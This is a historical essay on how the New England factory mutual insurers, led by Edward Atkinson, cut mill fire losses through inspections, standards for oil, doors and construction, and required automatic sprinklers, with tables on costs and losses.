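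Some owners were themselves cheated by sellers who claimed to offer good hose for less than it cost to make. The mutuals named reliable makers and later introduced a marked type, "Underwriter" hose, that inspectors could tell at once from cheap substitutes. In 1900 Atkinson still described hose as a constant difficulty because buyers kept looking for a lower price.

Another weakness was that quarterly inspections left a mill unchecked for about three months at a time, and someone could shut a valve or block a fire door on any day. The companies therefore gave members blank forms for inspecting and reporting on their own mills. A chapter on sprinklers in Zartman's collection similarly recommends that a chosen employee make frequent inspections and file a written report each time. According to that chapter, nearly a quarter of all recorded sprinkler failures happened because the water was shut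 off, and about as many because the equipment was defective or incomplete. But self-inspection relied on the honesty of the people the company was supposed to be checking, and an employee might hesitate to report his employer's neglect.

A mill could also earn the top rating honestly and still burn. In *Report on the Cocheco Mill Fire*, Fish (1907) told cotton manufacturers about a five-storey mill in Dover, New Hampshire, that the mutuals' inspectors had repeatedly rated "Excellent". It had sprinklers throughout, hose connections on every floor and a large steam pump. On the morning of 26 January 1907, soon after work began, a sprinkler on the fourth floor went off for no known reason. As instructed, the overseer had the valve shut, which cut off the water to a third of the mill's sprinklers.

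Within three to five minutes, a fire broke out on the floor below. The workers there did not know the water was off. They fought the fire with buckets and a hose, and wondered why the sprinklers did nothing. The men upstairs realized what was happening and ran down to open the valve, but workers leaving the mill crowded the hallway and delayed them. By then the fire had melted so many sprinklers open that the water pressure collapsed. Eventually the firefighters shut off the whole sprinkler system to save water for their hoses. Four people died in the building. Three of them had got out safely and gone back in, presumably for their clothes.

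Fish blamed the extent of the damage on the cold, about 25 degrees below zero, and on the floor beams. Each beam consisted of two timbers bolted together with a narrow gap between them, where fire could go on burning out of reach of the water. The inspectors could have seen these beams on any visit, but if they did, they did not think them serious enough to lower the mill's rating. Fish believed that much of what happened that day was new in the history of mill fires, and the accuracy of the mutuals' ratings was limited by their understanding of how mills burned.

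The closed valve was a different kind of failure, because the insurers had already warned mills never to shut a valve without leaving a responsible man beside it. Fish doubted that posting a man there would have changed much at Cocheco unless someone had also warned the overseer of the room below, and he wanted mills to make warning the overseer a fixed rule. He thought the mutuals' inspections were "all right as far as they go", and that without them mill managers might have become far more careless. But he suspected that surprisingly few employees in any mill knew where the main valves were. In its new mill, the Cocheco company put the valves high on the wall, beside an iron walkway that kept the men working them clear of the crowd.

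## How the mutuals traced causes of fire and set standards

Most of what the mutuals knew about how mills burned came from fires at the mills they insured. William Whiting had written down the circumstances of each fire for most of the Boston company's first thirty years, but nobody compiled his records until Atkinson did, soon after becoming president. Atkinson added what he could learn about the few important fires before Whiting's time and sorted all the fires by cause.

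The work then settled into a cycle. When many fires had the same cause, or one fire had been very costly, the companies examined the lamp, oil or door responsible and looked for a safer one. If they could not buy one, they had someone design one. They printed a specification, often with a list of makers they trusted, and their inspectors checked whether the mills were using the approved product. Whiting and his successors kept recording fires, so the companies could see whether the remedy had worked.

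The mutuals began with lanterns, because broken ones caused many fires and a large share of the losses. The Boston company examined the lanterns in its members' mills and found none that were safe, since they were poorly guarded and could melt at the joints. The only good lanterns on the market were expensive brass ones for railways, so the company worked with a manufacturer on a cheaper design, which took five years to perfect. Atkinson knew of no considerable loss from a faulty lantern in an insured mill after that study.

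The better lantern probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Electric light was replacing oil lamps in many mills, and sprinklers were putting out more fires while they were small. The original count was also uncertain, because a fire that destroys a mill usually destroys the evidence of how it began.

### Lubricating oil

Oil was the second great cause of fires, partly because of the cotton waste that workers used to wipe machinery. Animal and vegetable oils combine with oxygen in the air and give off heat. In a heap of oily waste the heat cannot easily escape, so the heap may eventually catch fire by itself. Mineral oil, which is made from petroleum, does not react this way. The companies found that adding 33 per cent of mineral oil to lard oil, or 25 per cent to sperm oil from whales, was enough to prevent spontaneous combustion. By 1900 mineral oils had almost removed this danger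 from cotton mills, although repair shops still needed pure lard oil for cutting tools.

Oily waste also explained why several mills had lost their roofs. Builders had boarded off the low space at the eaves, leaving a long hollow behind the boards. After a fire burned half of one such roof and stopped at a tower, someone looked behind the boards in the other half and found many rats' nests made of oily waste. Owners then took the boards out.

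But some mineral oils created another fire risk because they evaporated easily. A turning shaft rests on a film of oil in its bearing, and if the oil runs short, friction heats the metal. One fire began at a hot bearing at the end of a basement weaving room 200 feet long. It jumped from loom to loom, missing many of them, and melted the solder on a gas meter at the far end without scorching a towel that hung just below. Atkinson suspected that oil had evaporated from the bearings and that the moving looms had kept the vapour in layers in the air. A test supported his suspicion, as the oil lost 24 per cent in ten hours at 140 degrees, a temperature that heavy bearings quite often reached.

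The company then collected oil samples from various mills, along with figures from nearly a hundred cotton mills on how much oil they used and what they paid for it. Fifty-five of these mills made print cloth, a plain cotton cloth for printing, from similar yarns. Atkinson saw no good reason for their lubrication costs to differ.

| Oil in 55 print-cloth mills | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per gallon | $0.29 | $1.05 |
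| Gallons per 1,000 pounds of cloth | 1.3 | 2.84 |
| Cost per 1,000 pounds of cloth | $0.68 | $2.58 |

Some mills spent almost four times as much on oil as others for the same amount of cloth, and the owners who paid more per gallon did not use noticeably less. Atkinson printed the full table with numbers in place of the mills' names and told each owner only his own number. This let each owner compare his costs with the others' without competitors learning which were his. According to Atkinson, the owners all concluded that they knew little about the subject and that the others knew even less.

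To compare the oils properly, the company also had to measure friction. It tried the existing instruments and rejected them all, so John Ordway, a chemistry professor, invented a new one. The company found only one well-distilled, safe mineral lubricating oil, which was made under a patent. All the others had serious faults, mainly that they evaporated too fast.

Atkinson told the makers of these oils that he would publish a warning to every member never to buy or use them. They threatened to sue him for interfering with their business. He urged them to sue at once, because he wanted to publish the facts. As an alternative, he advised them to settle the patent rights and change how they distilled their oil, and they took the advice. A year later he wanted some of the volatile oil for experiments and could not find any on the market.

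Atkinson's warning was a serious threat to the oil makers because it would have reached many of their customers at once. It was also credible, since the mutuals sold no oil and lost money when a mill burned.

Atkinson could not recall a serious loss from a hot bearing after the investigation, though he gives no yearly counts from before and after it. The disappearance of the volatile oil is better evidence that the warning worked, because he tried to buy some and could not. Members also saved money. By 1900 the oils they used on ordinary cotton machinery cost from 13 to 30 cents a gallon, so the most expensive cost about as much as the lowest average price in the survey. A general fall in petroleum prices must explain part of the drop. Several members told Atkinson that over two years they had saved more on lubricants than they paid for insurance.

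### Doors, steam pipes and wiring

A fire door closes an opening in a brick wall to stop a fire from passing through. Many were made of iron, which warps in heat. One of the mutuals' heaviest early losses happened when the iron door between a picker room and the main mill warped and let the fire through.

C. J. H. Woodbury, an engineer who became a vice-president of the Boston company, recommended wooden doors instead when he lectured at Cornell University in 1887–88. He described the design in *The Evolution Of The Modern Mill Part 4*, in Scientific American Supplement. The door had two layers of dry pine boards inside a tight cover of tinned sheet iron. Wood conducts heat poorly, so the door kept its shape, and too little air reached the wood for it to burn. The surface of the wood charred while the rest stayed sound. Woodbury had seen such doors hold back a fire that destroyed four storeys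 of a building, and afterwards the doors needed only a coat of paint.

A tin-clad door was useless if its fixings burned. Atkinson examined a burned printing house where one had hung from an unprotected wooden frame. The frame had burned away and the door had fallen into the cellar, where he found it charred only a quarter of an inch deep. Woodbury's instructions were to fasten the hinges and latches directly to the wall.

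People also left fire doors open, especially when they were running from a fire. Woodbury hung his doors on a sloping rail and propped each one open with a jointed rod. Solder that melted at 163°F held the joint together. In a fire the solder melted, the rod folded and the door rolled shut. Atkinson had earlier invented a clumsier device on the same principle.

Steam pipes were harder to deal with, because many people doubted that they could set wood alight. In *Steam Pipes and Other Causes of Fires in Manufacturing Establishments*, Scientific American advised owners to keep the pipes clear of anything combustible and to leave an air space wherever one passed through a floor. It noted that people are at least careful around a stove, because they can see the fire. Atkinson kept a piece of a hotel's sill that a low-pressure steam pipe had ignited, but steam fitters still had doubts. The argument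 ended with the engine fire that caused the mutuals' largest combined loss, which started when the wooden casing around the engine's cylinder ignited after long contact with the hot metal. Atkinson had no record of an engine casing catching fire before, so a table of past causes could not have shown the risk.

The mutuals had little experience with electric light. Atkinson had seen it publicly displayed in Antwerp in 1877, and mills soon installed arc lamps on bare wires, sometimes with one wire directly above another. Fires were very frequent in the first year, though none was very costly. The companies' experts wrote rules for installing the equipment and published a list of accepted fittings. They later added to the rules but, according to Atkinson, never changed them on any important point. By 1900 the Boston company had not had a considerable loss from electricity.

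### Slow-burning construction

The companies applied the same reasoning to the whole building. Older mills had hollow floors, with boards or plaster nailed beneath the joists, and boarded-off spaces in the attic. Woodbury's *The Evolution Of The Modern Mill* describes how rubbish and vermin collected in these attic spaces and often caused fires. Fire Engineering's *Mill Construction* explains that hidden spaces also make a fire harder to fight, because they can trap and funnel it, keep it out of sight, and block water from hoses and sprinklers.

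Slow-burning construction eliminated the hollow spaces by laying thick planks directly on heavy beams, so nothing underneath had to be boxed in. The beams replaced ordinary joists, which were only two or three inches thick and one to two feet apart, according to Chest of Books' *Slow Burning Construction*.

Thick beams keep more of their strength in a fire than thin joists do. Suppose a fire chars one inch of wood from every exposed face. A joist two inches thick, exposed on both sides, burns through. A beam 12 inches wide and 14 deep, with the floor protecting its top, still has 10 by 13 inches of sound wood. A beam's strength in bending depends on its width multiplied by the square of its depth, so this beam keeps about 72 per cent of its original strength. The charcoal also shields the wood inside from the heat, as it does in a tin-clad door.

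McCullough writes in *Technology and Textile Mill Architecture in Canada* that British fireproof mills, with their iron frames and brick arches, generally lived up to their name. But bare iron loses strength when heated, and if the contents burned hotly enough, the cast-iron columns and beams could buckle and bring down the building. McCullough considers slow-burning mills less fire-resistant than these British mills. Slow-burning mills were meant to stay standing long enough for people to put the fire out, at a moderate building cost.

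To keep fire from climbing between floors, builders also put the stairs in a tower outside the main walls, with doors that could close it off. The Rosamond woollen mill in Almonte, Ontario, begun in 1866, had such a tower but also an open lift shaft in the middle of the building. McCullough judges that the shaft cancelled the tower's benefit.

Atkinson's record supports the design. In the mills insured under his supervision, no fire had burned through the thick plank floor of a working department. Fires that spread between floors had gone through the holes for driving belts, or past the doors into stairways and lift shafts. The one floor that burned through was in a storehouse, under a pile of jute. Sprinklers must have helped, since they put out many fires before the floor had burned for long.

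The design still had weak points, such as the gap inside the Cocheco mill's paired beams, which was itself a hidden space. Inspectors had little reason to think paired timbers were unusual. McCullough also describes beams of two timbers bolted together in a part of the Rosamond mill that he classes as slow-burning.

Some architects thought the mutuals should aim for more than slow-burning construction. In November 1881 the Boston Society of Architects sponsored a fire test to find out whether builders could do better. According to The Architecture Professor's *Part B. The Exterior Structure*, the test building was small, with porous terra-cotta columns and protective tiles on its wooden floors and beams. It burned for an hour and twenty minutes before men turned high-pressure hoses on it.

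The mutuals objected to fireproof mills mainly because of the cost. In *The Evolution Of The Modern Mill Part 2*, in Scientific American Supplement, Woodbury called a fireproof mill "commercially impossible", whatever engineers might build. The historian Sara Wermiel writes in *The Fireproof Building* that fireproof buildings cost so much more than ordinary ones that government contracts and building codes had to provide the incentive to develop them. Owners needed less incentive to build slow-burning mills because, as Woodbury found, the methods underwriters preferred also suited manufacturers. Some owners would have rebuilt anyway. One who had put up a single-storey mill beside an old one saved 6 per cent of the new building's cost each year on gas for lighting alone.

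### The engineers and the laboratory

Atkinson had no scientific training. He described his job as choosing experts and putting their findings into language that mill managers could use. Woodbury published one of the main technical works, *The fire protection of mills; and construction of mill-floors*, in 1882. It included tests of full-size wooden columns and reached a third edition by 1889. The companies' own tests of posts showed that the usual tapered post wasted wood and strength, and that a square post with its corners trimmed was better.

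Ordway also studied coverings for steam pipes. Some of the best mills still wrapped their pipes in straw or hair felt, which could slowly oxidize and catch fire. He found that magnesia was a good insulator. Charles Norton later tested newer coverings at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and found that asbestos, which many people had trusted, insulated poorly when packed solid. The chemist Ellen Richards did the first published research on cleaning wool with naphtha. Atkinson says that the method used in 1900 was based on her work and was safe, which helps explain why the mutuals allowed naphtha for cleaning wool but not for lighting.

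John Freeman worked for a water-power company in Lawrence, Massachusetts, for ten years before the mutuals hired him. Bush (1935) reports in *Biographical Memoir of John Ripley Freeman* that Freeman reorganized the inspection service, investigated the causes of fires, and ran experiments to improve and standardize equipment. The American Society of Civil Engineers gave him its Norman Medal in 1890 for a paper on the hydraulics of fire streams and again in 1891 for one on using a hose nozzle as a water meter.

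An engineer could work out how much water a mill's pump delivered by using a nozzle and a pressure gauge, because the flow through a nozzle depends on its width and the water pressure behind it. A smooth nozzle 1⅛ inches across, with 45 pounds of pressure per square inch at its base, delivers about 250 gallons a minute. A pump rated at 1,000 gallons a minute, like each of the two at Salem, should supply four such streams.

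Friction in pipes reduces the water pressure a pump can deliver. At the same flow, a four-inch pipe loses about 7.6 times as much pressure as a six-inch one, because the loss falls roughly with the fifth power of the diameter. Rust increases the loss, and the mutuals found old pipes half filled with it. M. M. Tidd, a hydraulic engineer whose advice they followed, said that anyone who laid a pipe as small as four inches for an important fire service "ought to be hung". After a study of friction in pipes, the mutuals increased the sizes they required.

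Under Freeman's supervision, the mutuals persuaded pump makers to build their best steam pumps to a single standard, the "Underwriter" pump. He also renewed the work on hose that led to the "Underwriter" hose. The mutuals named enough approved hose makers to keep them competing on price.

By 1900 the companies did most of their testing in a laboratory in the basement of 31 Milk Street, Boston, and shared its cost. Atkinson stressed that its experts had no outside interest in the pumps, oils or other products they judged. The staff investigated even small questions, such as whether rats could start fires by gnawing matches. One captive rat ignored the matches left around it for two weeks, then began to gnaw them and set them alight, while a second rat started at once.

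The laboratory also protected members from false claims. Promoters who were urging many members to buy a new fire extinguisher promised Atkinson samples for testing. After many weeks none had arrived, and he told members who asked that he suspected fraud.

### Mill fire brigades

Mills also needed people trained to use their fire equipment. Atkinson called a trained mill fire brigade one of the most vital safeguards and one of the hardest to secure, because owners were inclined to rely on the town's firemen. In the main factory cities, the head of each mill's brigade agreed in advance how to work with the city's fire chief, who by law took command at a fire. City firemen often, but not always, held back their hoses when sprinklers had a small fire nearly under control. At a watch-case factory where sprinklers had already put out a fire, a man from an outside protective crew threw out a tub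 of dirty water that contained about $600 worth of dissolved gold.

One of the Boston company's largest losses began when a watchman dropped his lantern into a box of grease and lint beneath some gears, starting a small, very smoky fire. He threw water on it, and flames shot up through the belt holes into the room above and destroyed the factory. William Rogers, the president of MIT, explained to Atkinson that the grease had been giving off hot gas that had too little air to burn. The water turned to steam, which carried the gas out into fresh air, where it caught fire almost explosively.

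### Advice, requirements and outsiders

Atkinson wanted owners to adopt safeguards because they understood them, "not because insisted upon as conditions of issuing policies of insurance". He also wrote that the companies required many safeguards as a condition of insurance, but the two statements applied to different safeguards. The mutuals required each mill to have two water supplies, each sufficient by itself, and did not tolerate benzine torches or stoves. In time they made automatic sprinklers a condition of cover.

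The mutuals relied more on persuasion where an owner could reasonably disagree. Most mills had heating pipes along the walls near the floor, where rubbish piled up against them, and Atkinson wanted owners to hang the pipes near the ceiling. Owners distrusted this idea more than any of his others. He coaxed doubters into trying it in one small room, and when the floor warmed properly, they moved the pipes throughout the mill. The companies also offered their building plans as guidance, and told owners not to treat the plans as a substitute for an architect. They sometimes accepted alternatives, such as wired glass in exposed windows that they would otherwise have wanted owners to brick up.

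Outsiders also used the standards. Mill architects and engineers could get the mutuals' circulars for free. Whiting directed the installation of roof hydrants and a powerful pump at a New York warehouse that the mutuals did not insure, and the hydrants later helped stop a fire that had already done about $4 million of damage. McCullough traces the use of slow-burning construction in Canadian mills from the 1860s. In the United States, it spread to shops and offices. Kidder's *Mill Construction* gives minimum timber cross-sections of 72 square inches for beams and 100 for posts. According to Fire Engineering, model building codes later accepted heavy timber as inherently fire-resistant without the laboratory tests they required for substitutes such as steel and concrete.

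Outside the membership, though, Atkinson could only give advice. He once wrote to a mayor about a building under construction in which cast-iron girders each carried a hundred tons of granite. He predicted how a fire there would spread and destroy the building opposite. The inspector agreed about the danger but could do nothing, because the plans were legal. The building burned seven years later, killing several people. Atkinson says that the fire marshal copied out his letter as the official report of the fire.

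## How automatic sprinklers became a condition of insurance

When Atkinson took over the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, the factory mutuals paid little attention to automatic sprinklers. By 1900 nearly every mill they insured had sprinklers, because the mutuals had made them a condition of insurance.

### Hand-operated pipes and automatic heads

Mills already had hand-operated sprinklers. In about 1852, the company that ran the canals at Lowell, Massachusetts, put up ceiling pipes with small holes along their length, and over the next thirty years many mills insured by the factory mutuals did the same. Dana (1919), in *Automatic Sprinkler Protection*, describes how these pipes worked. They stayed empty until someone found a fire and opened the valve for that floor. Water then ran from every hole in that floor's pipes, even if only one corner was burning, so much of it missed the fire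 and damaged stock the fire had not reached. Rust and paint could block the holes, and nobody could test the pipes without soaking the room.

Perforated pipes saved some mills, but they often failed. At the Border City Mill in Fall River in 1877, someone turned on the pipes and no water came, because a second valve further back was shut. The loss was $398,000. At the Flint Mill in 1882, the pipes on three floors ran at once and used more water than the mill could supply, and the fire destroyed the building. At the Sagamore mill in 1884, the fire reached the tower that held the valves before anyone could open them. Atkinson reports a similar failure in the fire where a gas explosion blew down the wall between two sections of a mill. The room where the fire started had pipes and firemen arrived promptly, but the heat had jammed the valves.

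In a heated building, the pipes of an automatic system are always full of water under pressure. Sprinkler heads screw into them eight to ten feet apart. In each head, levers or a strut hold a small valve shut, and solder that melts at about 160°F holds these parts together. Hot air from a fire rises to the ceiling and melts the solder in the nearest heads. The parts fall away, the water pushes the valve open, and the jet hits a small metal plate that scatters it as spray. Heads further away stay closed unless the heat reaches them too. In unheated buildings, where water would freeze, compressed air fills the pipes and holds back the water until a head opens.

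The solder was the usual mixture of four parts bismuth, two parts lead, one part cadmium and one part tin, which melts at a much lower temperature than any of the four metals alone. Atkinson had once seen the same effect when a fire in a warehouse basement burned through some woodwork and melted a lead water pipe, and the water nearly put the fire out. He later joked that he had missed a fortune by not seeing what this meant.

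### Parmelee and Grinnell

The first successful sprinklers came from outside the mutuals, from Henry Parmelee, who owned a piano factory in New Haven, Connecticut. According to a story that Dana repeats, Parmelee objected to his insurance rates after the Chicago and Boston fires and looked for protection that would justify lower rates. Allen had wanted a similar reduction from his insurer forty years earlier.

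Parmelee took out his first patent in 1874. A British officer, Stewart Harrison, had designed a better sprinkler head ten years before, but never patented it and apparently never sold it. The Parmelee head that mills bought was a nozzle under a brass cap soldered to the base. Water lay against the inside of the joint and carried away heat, so the solder melted slowly. In 1878 Frederick Grinnell, whose Providence firm installed the heads, hollowed out the base to keep water away from most of the joint. The hollow also let hot air reach the solder from the inside, as *H. S. Parmelee's Patent Automatic Sprinkler* explains.

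Parmelee's 1881 catalogue listed 214 plants with his sprinklers, 140 of them in New England, and 19 fires that the sprinklers had controlled. He was selling sprinklers, so he had little reason to list fires they had failed to control. The next year he tried to persuade British mill owners with a public test. According to Canutesoft's *History of fire sprinkler systems 1881-1888*, he and a local insurance company rented an old cotton mill in Bolton whose wooden floors had soaked up fifty years of oil.

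In 1882 Grinnell introduced his own sprinkler head. He made the solder heat quickly by moving it away from the water, and he changed the seal to stop leaks. The water came through a hole in a thin, flexible metal plate, and levers held a valve rigidly against the hole. Because the plate was larger than the valve, the water pushed the plate towards the valve harder than it pushed the valve away. Higher pressure therefore tightened the seal, whereas in most other heads it made leaks more likely. Grinnell's head soon became the standard in the United States.

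A patent dispute later threatened to make sprinklers more expensive. The owner of a patent on the use of a lever in sprinklers won a case in Chicago and then demanded a royalty on every sprinkler with a lever. Two or three million were already in place. The suit ended because Atkinson had published two devices that used a lever a year before the date of the patent. One was an automatic fire door, and the other was a valve that turned perforated pipes into an automatic system.

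### Doubts among insurers and owners

In 1875 a committee of the stock insurers' national association praised an automatic extinguisher that "cannot go to sleep or make blunders", but the association apparently did nothing more for about ten years. Dana gives much of the credit for the sprinkler's early development to the factory mutuals. He managed an underwriters' bureau whose tests had helped make sprinklers popular with stock insurers, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the mutuals.

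A few manufacturers, notably Edward Kilburn and Thomas J. Borden, started the experiment by putting automatic sprinklers in their mills on their own initiative. Atkinson consulted them in 1880, before promoting sprinklers to other members. He wrote that the work would have been much harder without their support and practical experience. Some of his fellow insurance officers were sceptical, and two were "positively opposed".

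One reasonable doubt was the underwriters' fear that a fire in a mule room would spread faster than the sprinklers could open. Mules were machines for spinning cotton yarn, with a long carriage that rolled back and forth across the floor. A fire then broke out in a mill that had replaced a dangerous roof with a plank one only a year earlier. It started under the new roof, and the sprinklers held it easily. Atkinson was sure that it would have destroyed the mill in its former condition. The new roof must have helped, but the fire showed that sprinklers could open in time.

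Owners worried that sprinkler heads would leak or burst and ruin their stock. In 1885 the mutuals wrote to plants with sprinklers, and 224 replied. They reported 63 leaks, and accidents, such as something striking a head, caused 41 of them. Forty-three leaks did no damage and the other 20 did slight damage.

Atkinson did not think the mutuals could wait until everyone agreed. He told his colleagues that sprinklers must become a condition of insurance, "cost what it might". One member, tired of his nagging, suggested that he take a sprinkler with him into the next life for his own protection. But Atkinson had become convinced that the mutual system would break down unless it could cope with the dangers of larger mills and faster machines.

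### Woodbury's tests

A company that required sprinklers also had to know which ones worked. In 1884 C. J. H. Woodbury, then an inspector for the Boston company, tested 19 models with the help of another inspector, F. E. Cabot. To compare how quickly they opened, he put them under a box, loaded each valve with the equivalent of 15 pounds per square inch of water pressure, and let in steam. The temperature in the box rose by 100 degrees in two minutes. When a head opened, it rang a bell in the next room.

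The fastest heads opened in 15 seconds, the slowest in 85, and Parmelee's in 52. Parmelee's ranked first for spreading water but let out the least, 2.14 cubic feet a minute at 20 pounds of pressure, compared with 4.38 for the head that let out the most. Yet Spon's *Extinguishing Compounds And Apparatus Part 2* quotes Atkinson as saying that experience with Parmelee's sprinklers had been a complete success. Even a slow sprinkler acted sooner than a man who had to discover the fire and run to a valve.

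In 1886 Woodbury ran a more realistic test. He hung the heads near the roof of a 20-by-30-foot building, connected them to water at 35 to 40 pounds of pressure, and lit wood shavings beneath them. The table compares some of the results Dana reports from the two tests.

| Make | Steam test, 1884 | Fire test, 1886 |
|---|---|---|
| Grinnell | 15 seconds | 1 min 4 s |
| Kane | 15 seconds | 6 min 12 s for one model; another stuck in 1 of 4 trials |
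| Walworth (link type) | 17 seconds | 6 min 55 s |
| Gunn | – | 1 min 34 s |
| Buell | – | Stuck in 3 of 5 trials |

Sprinkler heads that had opened within two seconds of each other in steam opened more than five minutes apart over a fire. Some of this difference could be due to the makers' frequent changes to their models. But steam heats metal quickly and evenly, while the heat from a small fire builds up slowly and unevenly, so the steam test may also have failed to reveal differences that mattered in a mill.

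The mutuals' approved list for 1886 contained Grinnell, Gunn, Walworth, Kane and Buell, some of which had stuck or opened very slowly. Dana does not explain why they were approved, but the makers may have corrected the faults first. After 1885 makers largely gave up heads in which water touched the solder, because these were too slow. They also dropped heads that sprayed through small holes, which could clog. Nearly all new models had an open outlet, a valve and a separate plate to scatter the water. Dana thought the insurers' tests and advice played an important part in this development, but that their discounts to owners with sprinklers were the strongest reason for the growth of the sprinkler business.

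Woodbury's tests could not show how a head would behave after twenty years. In 1884 he knew of no failure in 131 mill fires over seven years, and he concluded that age was unlikely to impair sprinklers. He also wrote that lead was the only material that had worked well for the valves of fast-opening heads. Both conclusions were wrong. Under constant pressure, the soft metal slowly molded itself to the hole and stuck. Forcing the valve off sometimes required 100 pounds of pressure or more. The early types of sprinkler stayed in good condition for only about ten years. Grinnell's early heads gave good service for twenty or thirty years before underwriters condemned all of them as defective.

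An owner could easily miss that a sprinkler head had deteriorated, because an old head looked much like a new one with a little dirt on it. The only reliable check was to take some heads down and heat them. As late as 1909, a sprinkler specialist from the Hartford Fire Insurance Company wrote in Zartman's collection that well-designed heads had shown no sign of deteriorating with age alone.

A good sprinkler head also needed a dependable water supply. Woodbury advised owners with a tank to place its base at least ten feet above the sprinklers, so that gravity would supply some pressure. Other insurers began to require a tank after losses. In October 1888 the Harkness Fire Extinguisher Co, which made sprinklers, told a customer that underwriters in New York and New England would no longer accept a system that relied on a pump alone. Several buildings with such systems had burned in the previous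 twelve months.

### From loose stock to the whole mill

The mutuals at first required sprinklers only in rooms where people worked with loose cotton or wool, where the danger of a fast fire was most obvious, and not in weaving rooms or engine rooms. This saved members money, and the companies' records seemed to support it. Before the explosion that cost the Boston company $225,000, no fire that began in a weaving department had caused it a considerable loss. Atkinson wrote that until then the company could not rightly have insisted on sprinklers in a building used only for weaving.

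The mill where the engine fire broke out met this first standard. It had sprinklers over the loose stock but none over the looms or the engine. At the last renewal, the Boston company had made the owner agree to extend the sprinklers to the whole premises, but the fire came six weeks before that work was due to finish. The alterations had left the existing steam pump and its pipe exposed, so the fire disabled both. The sprinklers in the other rooms presumably had too little water by the time the fire reached those rooms.

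Atkinson believed that sprinklers in the engine room would have prevented this loss. That is plausible, because the fire began at a known point inside a room, and sprinklers work best while a fire is small.

The weaving fire and the engine fire showed the same flaw in the first standard. The companies had put sprinklers where fires had often started, but some of their worst losses began in places with no history of serious fires. A sprinkler there would probably never open, but if it did, it might save the whole mill. Atkinson later made it a rule to put a sprinkler "wherever one can be put", especially where a fire seemed impossible. He told members to beware of anyone who said his mill could not burn.

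One owner who had fully protected his mill asked Atkinson whether he should put a sprinkler over the tail race, the channel that carries water away from the mill wheel. Atkinson told him he didn't need one, but said he did watch tail races, because burning kerosene had once floated down a river and into one at night, and the companies had paid for the damage.

The work of installing sprinklers in members' mills was more than half done by 1890 and finished by 1900.

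### How well sprinklers worked

The mutuals' best comparison covers fires between 1877 and 1887, and Dana also gives average losses for a longer period.

| Average loss per fire | 1877–1887 | 1877–1894 |
|---|---|---|
| With sprinklers | $1,081 (205 fires) | $1,360 |
| Without sprinklers | $17,613 (759 fires) | $16,104 |

The average fire without sprinklers cost about 16 times as much as the average fire with them in the first period, and about 12 times as much in the longer period.

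These figures probably exaggerate what sprinklers did. The first owners to buy them, such as Kilburn and Borden, may have been unusually careful in other ways, with better floors, pumps and fire brigades. The companies also counted a fire as sprinklered only if it started in a part of the mill that had sprinklers. At the Plymouth Cordage Company in 1885, a fire started in a picker house where workers were still installing sprinklers, then burned a separate mill that already had them. Under this rule, the loss of that mill would not count against sprinklers. Unreported small fires could distort the averages too. A sprinkler that opens leaves wet stock and a head to replace, so the owner is likely to report the fire, while workers in a mill without sprinklers might put out a similar fire with a bucket and never mention it.

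These biases are unlikely to account for a twelvefold difference, because the wider record also shows sprinklers stopping fires early. The Hartford specialist in Zartman's collection reports on 8,942 fires in buildings with sprinklers over more than twelve years. Sprinklers alone put out 65 per cent of them, and were practically useless in about 5 per cent. In four-fifths of the fires, no more than twelve heads opened. At 30 pounds of pressure, each head delivers about 30 gallons a minute, so a few heads could drench a small fire while leaving the rest of the floor dry.

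### What they cost and how soon they paid

Atkinson put the average cost of sprinklers in 1900 at 3 cents per square foot of floor, or about 1 per cent of the value of the property. In 1883 he had estimated $2,000 an acre, which is about 4.6 cents per square foot, so the price seems to have fallen by a third. Pumps, yard pipes and hydrants cost up to another 5 cents.

A mill worth $100,000 would therefore need about $1,000 of sprinklers. The time needed to recover this sum depends on how much the owner would otherwise have lost to fire. The table gives three estimates, which leave out interest, upkeep and the cost of pumps.

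| Assumption | Yearly saving | Years to recover $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses fall from 16.5 cents per $100 insured, the Boston company's fifty-year average, to the 10 cents Atkinson expected with full protection | $65 | 15 |
| An unprotected mill loses 40 cents per $100, and sprinklers halve this | $200 | 5 |
| An unprotected mill loses 40 cents per $100, and sprinklers cut this by 94 per cent, as the 1877–1887 figures imply | $375 | 2.7 |

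The 40 cents is the average loss in the earlier example, which gives each mill a 1-in-250 chance of burning down in a year. The first estimate is probably too long for a mill with no sprinklers, because the fifty-year average includes two decades in which many mills already had them. The third is probably too short, because it takes the comparison of fires at face value. About five years seems reasonable for a dangerous mill, and ten or more for one that was already fairly safe. The Hartford specialist likewise wrote that owners quite often recovered the cost through lower premiums in four or five years. But he worked for a stock insurer, and those generally charged more to begin with, so they had more room to cut premiums.

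Atkinson said in 1900 that members had long ago more than recovered the cost of all their fire protection through smaller losses and larger dividends. On his average figures, a mill would have had to install sprinklers by about 1885 to recover the cost of the sprinklers alone by 1900. Many mills installed them later, so he may have been too optimistic about the average member. But he also thought that owners perhaps gained even more from avoiding long stoppages, which the table does not include.

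A member who installed sprinklers alone would have gained little through his dividend. Suppose a mutual has 400 equal members, and one spends $1,000 on sprinklers that save the common fund $200 a year. If his premium stays the same, his share of the saving is 50 cents a year. If all 400 install them, the fund saves $80,000 a year and each member gets his full $200. The company could solve this by charging less for mills with sprinklers or by requiring every member to have them. Making them a condition of insurance also protected careful members from paying for large fires at mills whose owners had put off the expense.

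Stock insurers eventually charged less to insure buildings with sprinklers as well. In 1886 their rating body for New England set up a committee to approve devices, set standards and fix rates. *On Safeguarding of Life in Theaters* (1905) reports that insurers charged the main Chicago theatres an average of 3.7 per cent a year on their buildings, while the same companies would insure a first-class cotton mill with full sprinkler protection for a small fraction of 1 per cent.

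## How far losses fell, and how good the evidence is

The gap between premiums for theatres and for cotton mills is only a loose guide to the difference in fire losses. A policy could be cheap because there were few fires, because the insurer had low expenses, or because it returned part of the premium. Judging the mutuals therefore requires separating fire losses from the premium a member paid at the start and from his net cost after the dividend.

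Atkinson does not give losses, expenses or dividend rates by decade, so his figures allow only a partial table. All amounts are per $100 insured.

| | Premium | Fire losses |
|---|---|---|
| Boston company, 1850–51 | $1.00 | Not given |
| Boston company, 1878 | 85 cents | Not given |
| All factory mutuals, 1878 | About 90 cents | Not given |
| Boston company, 1850–1900 | Not given | 16.5 cents |
| All insured property in the United States, 1899 | About 66 cents | About 46 cents |

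The national figures are rough, mainly because the amount insured is uncertain. Atkinson puts American fire insurance premiums for 1899 at $132.2 million, and Hopkins and Bond, in *Annual Fire Losses In The United States For Fourteen Years*, put insurers' losses that year at $92.7 million. Atkinson thought the amount insured exceeded $20 billion, but he may have meant the value of the property, much of which was only partly insured. He also thought the mutuals had about 4 per cent of the country's business, which would make the amount insured $25 billion and the national loss 37 cents per $100 insured.

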